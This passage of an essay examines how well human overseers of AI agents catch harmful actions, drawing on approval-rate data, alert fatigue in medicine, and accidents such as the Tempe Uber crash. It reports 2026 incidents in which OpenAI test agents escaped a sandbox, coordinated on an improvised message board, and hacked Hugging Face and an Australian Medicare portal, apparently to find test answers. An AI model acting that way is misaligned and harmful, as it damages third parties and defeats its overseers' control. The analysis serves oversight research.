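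The miss rate of 86 per cent is well above the 55 per cent that Hossain and colleagues measured with their plainest message. The older research would predict this difference, since these testers were busy with code and met only one dangerous command. They also worked in an environment built for the study, so a wrong approval could not damage anything of their own. The decline over a session is the most direct evidence so far for approval fatigue. But Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

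In the earlier calculation, a harmful action lost 40 and a good one gained 1, so an agent that acts alone does net good only if fewer than 2.4 per cent of its actions are harmful. An overseer who misses 86 per cent of the harmful actions and never refuses a good one raises that limit only to 2.8 per cent.

The testers' result does not show how often real requests are harmful either. If users caught 13.6 per cent of harmful requests and every refusal was justified, a 97 per cent approval rate would fit an agent whose requests were harmful 22 per cent of the time. It would equally fit an agent that never proposed any harm, if users refused only harmless requests. The true rate of harmful requests is presumably much closer to zero than to 22 per cent.

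Claude Code users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, so they are capable of saying no. However, a user can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which doesn't require skill at spotting danger.

The 97 per cent also excludes actions that users had chosen not to be asked about. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, so even an agent that would have waited for approval had no overseer to give it.

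Anthropic sells the agent and published these figures to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. Outsiders cannot inspect the sessions. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Some harmful actions therefore got past human reviewers, but the figure is hard to generalise because flagged sessions are not typical, and an AI model graded them.

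Collections of real mistakes also leave out those that a person approved and nobody noticed. Anthropic's engineers tested their automated check on 52 overreaching actions from employees' sessions, each of which the employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. An unnoticed mistake would not stand out in the small company's log either, where the approval that lost the contracts looks like the other thirty.

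### Approving more and interrupting more

Instead of approving or refusing each action, a user can let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users do both more often. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent among experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.

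Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Users who check each action beforehand seldom need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run on its own interrupt it when it goes wrong. If so, experienced users may oversee the agent better than new ones, even though they approve more. This fits Moray and Inagaki's argument that a sensible supervisor does not watch a reliable machine constantly.

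The two trends have other explanations, several of which Anthropic gives. Experienced users may take on harder work that needs more correction. Manual approval was the default, so some users may simply have taken a while to change the setting. Both trends are averages over everyone with a given amount of experience, so they would look the same if one group of experienced users approved everything and another group did the interrupting. Users who disliked the agent probably left before their 750th session.

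Why users interrupt matters more for the off-switch than how often they do. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Next came users who had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. None of these categories names a harmful action, though "corrections" and "excessive" could cover some. So the 9 per cent mostly measures people steering the work, and an overseer can be good at that and still miss the rare command that destroys something.

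Turn length also limits how useful a stop button is. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a user who glances away may miss the whole turn. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will read a log for that long.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous, and only 0.8 per cent of actions seemed irreversible, but people were less involved in the work that was hardest to check.

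On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This behaviour would let a corrigible agent compensate for a distracted overseer. But Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. Asking what a vague request means also doesn't warn the overseer that a request is dangerous.

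### What developers do instead of watching

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The interviews took place in the summer of 2025. All 17 were experienced users, and 12 worked at Microsoft. Passi also co-wrote the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the two works are not fully independent.

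The developers rarely watched an agent work, partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning as it ran, and those who did only skimmed it. They noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Two of them found that correcting an agent midway was inefficient and unreliable, and one would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

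They put more effort in before and after the run than during it. Beforehand, some listed things the agent must never delete, and many worked out a plan with it. Afterwards, instead of doing a full review, they assumed the agent had followed the plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. In unfamiliar territory they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit".

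Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. That seems fair for routine work. But reviewing a plan is a good substitute for reviewing the actions only if the agent kept to the plan, and an off-switch matters most when the agent did not. Passing tests are no safer a substitute, as Dissanayake and colleagues showed by planting silent defects. One developer took no shortcuts and approved every line individually because colleagues relied on his or her understanding of the code.

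Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A deletion may leave no trace in the finished code, so a thorough review afterwards can miss it.

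Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users probably both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, so this difference does not show that knowledge makes people careless. But it does suggest that awareness offers little protection, as Skitka found when she told students to verify the aid's advice. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, 251 of them for finishing too quickly.

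Some developers have delegated supervision to AI agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* describes one who assigned agents to notice when another agent was stuck, and others who looked at code only after agents had reviewed it several times. Approval records from such a project would show a person agreeing at the end, though agents would have done much of the checking by then.

### Warnings that doctors override

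Medicine has a longer record of people clicking past messages. Prescribing software warns a doctor that two drugs interact or that a patient has an allergy, and the doctor can accept the warning or override it. Overriding a warning is like approving an agent's request, because in both cases the person lets the action go ahead.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of some 326,000 drug warnings. They accepted reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, more often, but the typical clinician still accepted only 19.4 per cent. Once a clinician had overridden a drug warning, repeats of that warning for the same patient within the year were also overridden 99.9 per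 cent of the time.

Like the approval rate, these numbers are ambiguous evidence of inattention. Doctors often know things the software does not, for instance that a patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble. Ancker and colleagues stress that many overrides are appropriate, but with more than a million alerts they could not check which ones were.

The researchers tested which factors were associated with overriding reminders. Acceptance was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who received three more than a colleague would accept about a third of the share that the colleague did. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of new reminders did not steadily decline over time either. Of six that the researchers followed, only the one about flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a drop, probably because patients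 had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

So the medical records point to the number and repetitiveness of messages as the problem, not the months spent receiving them. This need not conflict with the decline among Anthropic's testers, which happened within a single session. But the direction of cause is uncertain, because a reminder that a clinician ignores may reappear at the next visit, so ignoring reminders could produce more of them. If the number of messages is the cause, that is a problem for a design like Nayebi's, whose agent asks whenever it can.

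Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug warning, though even they accepted only 0.9 per cent of them. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may be readier to follow the software because they have less training in pharmacology. Override rates therefore depend on who receives the warnings as well as on the warnings themselves, and they don't show which group was right.

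### Whether the skill fades

The 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues directly tested, in medicine, Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence in its search. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Nineteen experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

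The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall of six percentage points in three months. The fall is therefore weaker confirmation than its size suggests.

A later Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3 per cent before the AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal, a difference well within chance. Inexperienced endoscopists did better with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their rate at the end was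 about the same as at the start.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced endoscopists includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, close to the fall in the Polish study. The studies also used different measures. The experienced Norwegians did no better while they had the AI, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. Training may also matter. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better later results for trainees who had learned with AI, though from only six endoscopists.

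One suggestive result therefore supports Bainbridge's claim, and one inconclusive result counts against it. Both cover months, whereas she worried about years away from the controls. These endoscopists also still handled the camera in every examination, which gave them much more practice than an employee gets from only approving an agent's deletions.

### When a rule requires an overseer

Governments often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Green reviewed policies that do this for government algorithms. Mitchell and colleagues cite his review to support their claims that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but seldom address whether a person could do it at each decision.

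An agency's compliance records can hide a failure to review cases, because an official who reads every case and agrees with the algorithm each time leaves the same approvals as one who approves every case without reading it.

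## Accidents and incidents in which the overseer did not step in

Accident investigators often have more evidence than an approval log provides, because they recover video, sensor data and messages. This evidence lets us ask the same questions about very different cases: could the person have stopped the system, what did they know, when could they have known it, and what did the investigators conclude?

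When no one stepped in, the overseer may have been inattentive and missed a warning in plain view, or may have been paying attention but never received the information that mattered. It is also possible that nobody had the job of watching. Better rest or motivation might help an inattentive overseer, but it would not help one whose screen showed nothing wrong.

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that an overseer cannot fail, such as the assumption in Carey and Everitt's theorem that the overseer is vigilant with probability 1. But one case is almost no evidence of how often overseers fail, because investigators study the watches that ended badly and nobody writes a report when a test driver brakes in time. The same fatal lapse could come from an overseer who misses one emergency in a hundred or from one who misses nine in ten. Investigators also know which signal mattered,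 while the overseer had to pick it out from all the others.

### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel as the vehicle's operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

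The operator could have braked, steered, accelerated or pushed down a red knob at any moment, and any of these would have switched the system off immediately. The car therefore met the obedience condition about as well as any machine can. Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over to avoid a collision. Operators also had to report unusual events on a tablet, so they sometimes had to look away from the road to do their job.

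The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second loop of a set route. Its recorded data and the camera facing the operator give an unusually exact account of who knew what:

| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never predicts that she will cross | Looking down towards her phone |
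| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, holds back its brakes for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour (63 kilometres an hour) when it hit the pedestrian. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause the system checked the hazard again, and the operator was supposed to take over. She was the main safeguard in an emergency, yet the system did not alert her when one began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving, without fully replacing them.

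An earlier alert would not have been enough by itself. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity on that road, so it would need about 21 metres to stop from 44 miles an hour. At that speed, it covers 21 metres in 1.1 seconds. If the system had sounded its alert when it first detected the emergency, the operator would have had about a tenth of a second to start braking in time to stop. Only someone already watching the road could have prevented the collision, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity.

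The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It ruled out fatigue, drugs and inexperience. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. The other contributing factors were weak state oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where there was no crosswalk.

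The overseer in this case was inattentive, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The experiments on complacency make that plausible, but one crash is not enough to establish whether the car's usual reliability led her to look away or whether she would have looked at her phone in any dull job.

### Pilots without the right picture

The crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, had far more training than the operator in Tempe, and there is no suggestion that they were looking at their phones. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, summarises the French investigators' final report. Ice on parts of the aircraft made its speed readings inconsistent, and the autopilot shut off. The crew's responses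 then put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

The automation had already stopped by itself, so the pilots did not need to switch it off. They had full authority but needed to understand what was happening. A computer voice was calling out "stall", but there were so many other alerts that the crew had great difficulty recognising the situation. In the dark and within minutes, they had to pick out the one warning that mattered, without the benefit of hindsight.

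This differs from the mode errors that Sarter and Woods provoked in their simulator, where pilots were wrong about what the automation was doing. The Air France crew had taken over and knew the autopilot was off, but they did not understand the condition of the aircraft. Airbus's design may have contributed, because its hard limits keep pilots within the aircraft's safe range in normal flight, so stalls are rare and crews get little practice in recognising them. Critics argued after the crash that such protection had eroded pilots' skills. Bainbridge had predicted this, though we cannot tell from a single crash how much skill this crew had lost.

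Two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had added software, known as MCAS, to keep the aircraft stable and prevent stalls. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained the change to them well, so they lacked information they needed as overseers.

Before the crashes, Boeing had rated the danger of MCAS activating by mistake, based on assumptions about how pilots would respond. Kahn and colleagues quote the NTSB's finding that, on the three flights it reviewed, the pilots' responses differed from one another and did not match those assumptions. This is a close parallel to a corrigibility proof that fails because of its premise about the overseer. The pilots had an off-switch, but they did not use it in the way the safety case relied on.

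### Patriot and Aegis

Accidents with two American air-defence systems show how much an organisation's habits shape its overseers. The army's Patriot and the navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, can guide missiles to shoot them down, and offer similar levels of automation. In one mode a person must confirm each launch request, which is much like the approval messages that AI agents send. In the most automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

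Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services used similar technology in opposite ways. The army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because operators have very little time to decide how to respond to an incoming ballistic missile. Its training relied on rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War.

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them the system misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents it was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the launch against a misidentified target. So the required human approval, a working off-switch, did not prevent the error. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the system's performance in 2005 and blamed a chain of human and mechanical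 failures. It also criticised the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. The operators were present and had authority, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the machine.

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The navy had taught its crews to doubt the equipment, and one training manual warned that the electronic system for telling friend from enemy might not be working. Several sailors also shared the task of identifying an aircraft.

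The Vincennes case complicates the idea that scepticism is the remedy for automation bias. The Aegis crew had the correct identification and rejected it. No amount of deference by the machine could have helped, because the harmful decision came from the people. Their error was the reverse of the Patriot operators', who accepted a wrong identification, so an overseer can err in either direction.

The comparison is weaker evidence that the services' policies caused these errors. The navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show how the Vincennes crew had trained. The incidents also happened 15 years apart, in different kinds of fighting, and nobody counted how often each system's crews made the right decision. Kahn and colleagues conclude only that organisational choices shape automation bias and that neither approach removes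 the risk.

### How OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face

In Tempe, the overseer was in the car, but in the 2026 incidents with AI agents, the people responsible were rarely watching while the harm took place, so how long they took to find out matters most.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards deliberately switched off to measure their full abilities. Some agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test. The timeline below comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

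| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still did not know of the message board in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
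| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of an internal software service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | Took the service offline and tightened restrictions |
| 7 July | – | Restarted the hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
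| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to a hacking evaluation | Began an investigation, and saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had collected turned out to match those taken from Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI could have stopped the evaluations on any of these dates. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI connected the evaluations to the attack and stopped them within hours. Until then, Hugging Face had detected the attack but did not know its source, and OpenAI, whose systems carried it out, did not know an attack had happened.

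In May somebody noticed, but the people who decide whether to stop a run did not hear about it. Those who dealt with the damaged service on 5 July therefore did not know what colleagues had known for more than five weeks, and they let the evaluations resume two days later.

On 27 June the relevant staff had an alert, a correct explanation of where it came from and time to think, but they still let the run continue. Of the events in this case, this comes closest to an error of judgement by an overseer. OpenAI does not explain the staff's reasoning. They may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, since hacking tests are meant to produce suspicious activity. As in the search experiments, people who rarely see a real target may also want stronger evidence before they act.

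Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, which came from evaluations that started later. An earlier response to the May sighting could have mattered more. The research model that did most of the damage had been training while agents had access to the unauthorised message board and the internet, and OpenAI found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

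Between 8 and 13 July, nobody at OpenAI appears to have seen what the agents were doing. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but it had concentrated them on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research runs like these. It now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it expanded that monitoring after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the one on 27 June did not lead anyone to press stop.

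Outside investigators examined only part of this. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, where they studied the agents' behaviour for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The decisions of late May, 27 June and 5 July fall outside that period, so the public account of them comes from OpenAI, whose staff made them.

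OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them, but the article summarises OpenAI's report, so it is not independent confirmation. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents in training and testing.

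On 27 June, OpenAI staff let the run continue without establishing that it was harmless. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive.

The agents were hardly corrigible, since they worked around restrictions that OpenAI had imposed. But OpenAI's account doesn't describe any agent defying an order to stop. The incident therefore shows little about whether these agents would have obeyed an off-switch, though it does show how late people were to use one.

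### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack set off alarms, but an earlier incident in Australia apparently did not. OpenAI discovered the earlier incident only by going back through its records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public product was researching medical spending. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public files. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

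OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face prompted the review. No one at OpenAI is known to have learned of the break-in until 55 days after it happened, and they might never have learned of it if other agents had not caused a scandal in the meantime.

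OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. On 10 September it emailed a public address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs. Staff found the message about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

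OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the response. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

It would be misleading to call anyone in this case an inattentive overseer, because no person can follow billions of runs and no account of the incident mentions anyone whose job was to follow this one. The break-in took about an hour at most, so even a person who received an alert would have had to act quickly. The Australian officials had even less chance to step in, because they did not know that an AI agent was there and had no switch to turn it off.

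OpenAI's staff might even count as vigilant under Carey and Everitt's definition. They had no information about this particular run, and the average research run was presumably worth continuing, so nothing they knew obliged them to stop it. A company could therefore formally meet the definition without monitoring its runs at all.

In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, AI companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their systems, and a new regulator will oversee security controls during development. Until then, companies decide whether to tell anyone. A duty to report could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the 55 days before that, when OpenAI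 had not yet looked and so had nothing to report.

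## Ways to stop relying on a vigilant overseer, and how well they work

OpenAI's agents kept running for weeks before somebody decided to stop them. A designer who expects such lapses can support the overseer better, make the system stop when nobody responds, make the agent responsible for keeping its overseer informed, or let the agent decide for itself when to stop. Experiments with people have mainly tested the first approach, so the case for the others rests mostly on reasoning.

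### Fewer requests and shorter shifts

Mitchell and colleagues sort the ways to support an overseer into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The overseer records a view before seeing the agent's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change their mind |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do without approval, review of related actions in one batch, automatic checks where no judgement is necessary |
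| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and refusal rates, planting known errors, auditing past decisions |
| Training and exercises | Doing the underlying task regularly without AI, learning to notice one's own fading attention |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts |
| Role design | Choosing overseers who know the subject, rewarding scrutiny, and keeping approval away from people who gain from it |

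Most of the list comes from earlier research, and a few proposals are the paper's own. The list has not been tested as a package. The paper usefully distinguishes measures that keep working when the overseer's judgement fails (breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits) from a prompt to think harder, which depends on that judgement.

Asking less often should help even an employee who doesn't get tired, because if the requests removed are mostly harmless, the employee has reason to be more suspicious of the rest. In the earlier example, harmful requests look two standard deviations more suspicious than harmless ones. If the agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and asks about every one, an employee who minimises errors catches about one of the ten. If an automatic rule lets 900 harmless actions through without asking, ten of the remaining 100 requests are harmful, and the employee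 catches four or five. Even if the rule wrongly lets two harmful actions through, the employee catches about three of the other eight.

The real gain would be smaller, because the rule removes the requests that are easiest to recognise as harmless and leaves those that are harder to tell from harmful ones. The rule also has to be good, and most of the rules that Claude Code users wrote for themselves let almost anything run.

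Rotating overseers has less potential to help. If fatigue explains why Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, a fresh person every 20 requests might keep the refusal rate near its early level of 17 per cent. Even at that rate, overseers would approve about five in six dangerous commands.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported the best-known trial of friction in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

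Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance of advice. They had to choose first and could then revise their choice, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it. A further group had no AI. The table shows how well people picked out the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
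|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI, and results across all meals did not improve. By subtraction, people in the forcing designs were right about 67 per cent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72 per cent for those who saw the advice at once. That difference is a rough estimate and may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing helps overall only when bad advice is common or especially harmful. With an AI that was wrong one time in twenty, accepting bad advice would have to be about five times as harmful as failing to follow good advice for forcing to be worthwhile.

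The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that recording a judgement first works better than a 30-second wait.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. The more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A company that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction would therefore tend to choose a less protective one. Users also often remove safeguards that slow them down when they can. For example, a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off.

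Friction also helped some people more than others. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, people who enjoy mental effort went from 2 to 11 per cent correct when the AI was wrong, while the improvement among the rest could have been due to chance. The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it cannot show whether the benefit lasts. Employees who have to type a reason before every approval may soon start repeating the same reason out of habit.

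### Planting errors to measure the miss rate

Someone who searches for rare targets usually never learns which ones they missed. Peltier and Becker (2017, *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*) tried to make up for this by tracking people's eyes and marking the parts of an image they had already searched, but it did not help.

Airports use a more direct method called threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the pictures of real bags. Screeners see threats more often and learn whether they caught each added image, and the airport can measure their hit rates. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

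Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport where screeners caught 88 per cent of the planted images. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images. After correction for how the researchers chose the images, 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 per cent of images projected onto loose items in a tray but 8 per cent of those projected onto bags.

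Some planted images may therefore be too easy to spot, which would make the 12 per cent miss rate too low. If the screeners caught every unrealistic image, they missed about 18 per cent of the realistic ones. A real attacker would also try to hide the weapon. Both figures are far below 95 per cent, the worst miss rate for baggage screeners that *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites, so the miss rate depends heavily on the choice of test.

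Planted errors also change how people work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested two ways of using the same amount of labour in a simplified laboratory search. In one, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person searched each image, and planted targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4 to 44 per cent. The participants knew about the planted targets, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. In the more realistic of two experiments, planting raised both hits and false alarms and left sensitivity about the same. An earlier method, short bursts of frequent targets, loses its effect within a few dozen images.

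*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and reached a similar conclusion. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The shift in how much evidence they demanded may be exaggerated, since smaller studies reported larger shifts. Feedback after every image made the shift larger, probably because most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. A company that told its employee after every request that the approval had been correct might therefore make the employee more reluctant to report errors. It would do better to give feedback mainly on the planted errors.

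Measuring a miss rate takes many planted requests. If an employee misses 6 of 30, the estimate is 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 8 to 39 per cent. For the company to be equally confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the employee would need to catch about 300 in a row. The planted requests must do nothing if the employee approves them. The company should plant them itself, because an agent that invented harmful requests would be deceiving its overseer.

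Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses a planted error should get a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that overseers may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing any better.

### When silence stops the system

A dead-man's switch stops a machine unless a person keeps doing something, such as holding down a pedal in a train's cab. The company's approval messages already work this way for single actions, since the agent does not delete a folder until someone answers. With a stop button, the machine keeps running unless someone presses it. In Overman and Bayati's model, the proposed action likewise goes ahead if the agent asks and the person is not overseeing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 taxonomy of agent failures, includes incidents in which agents took consequential actions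 without pausing for approval, or faster than anyone could reasonably react. Only a default that stops the agent would have helped in those incidents.

Changing the default turns misses into false alarms. Suppose an overseer responds 70 per cent of the time, and when responding misses 20 per cent of harmful actions and stops 5 per cent of good ones. As before, 5 per cent of actions are harmful and each good one gains 1:

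| When nobody responds | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Value per action if harm loses 40 | Value per action if harm loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action goes ahead | 44% | 3.5% | +0.04 | +0.70 |
| The system stops | 14% | 33.5% | +0.35 | +0.56 |

The default matters only when nobody responds, so the company should choose the default it would choose if it had no overseer. If a harmful action loses 40, unsupervised actions are worth −1.05 each on average, so the agent should stop when nobody responds. If a harmful action loses 10, they are worth +0.45 each on average, so the agent should continue.

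This kind of default also lets part of the formal theory apply when the overseer is absent or asleep. If silence counts as a request for shutdown, such an overseer satisfies Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition, and only a wrong approval can violate it.

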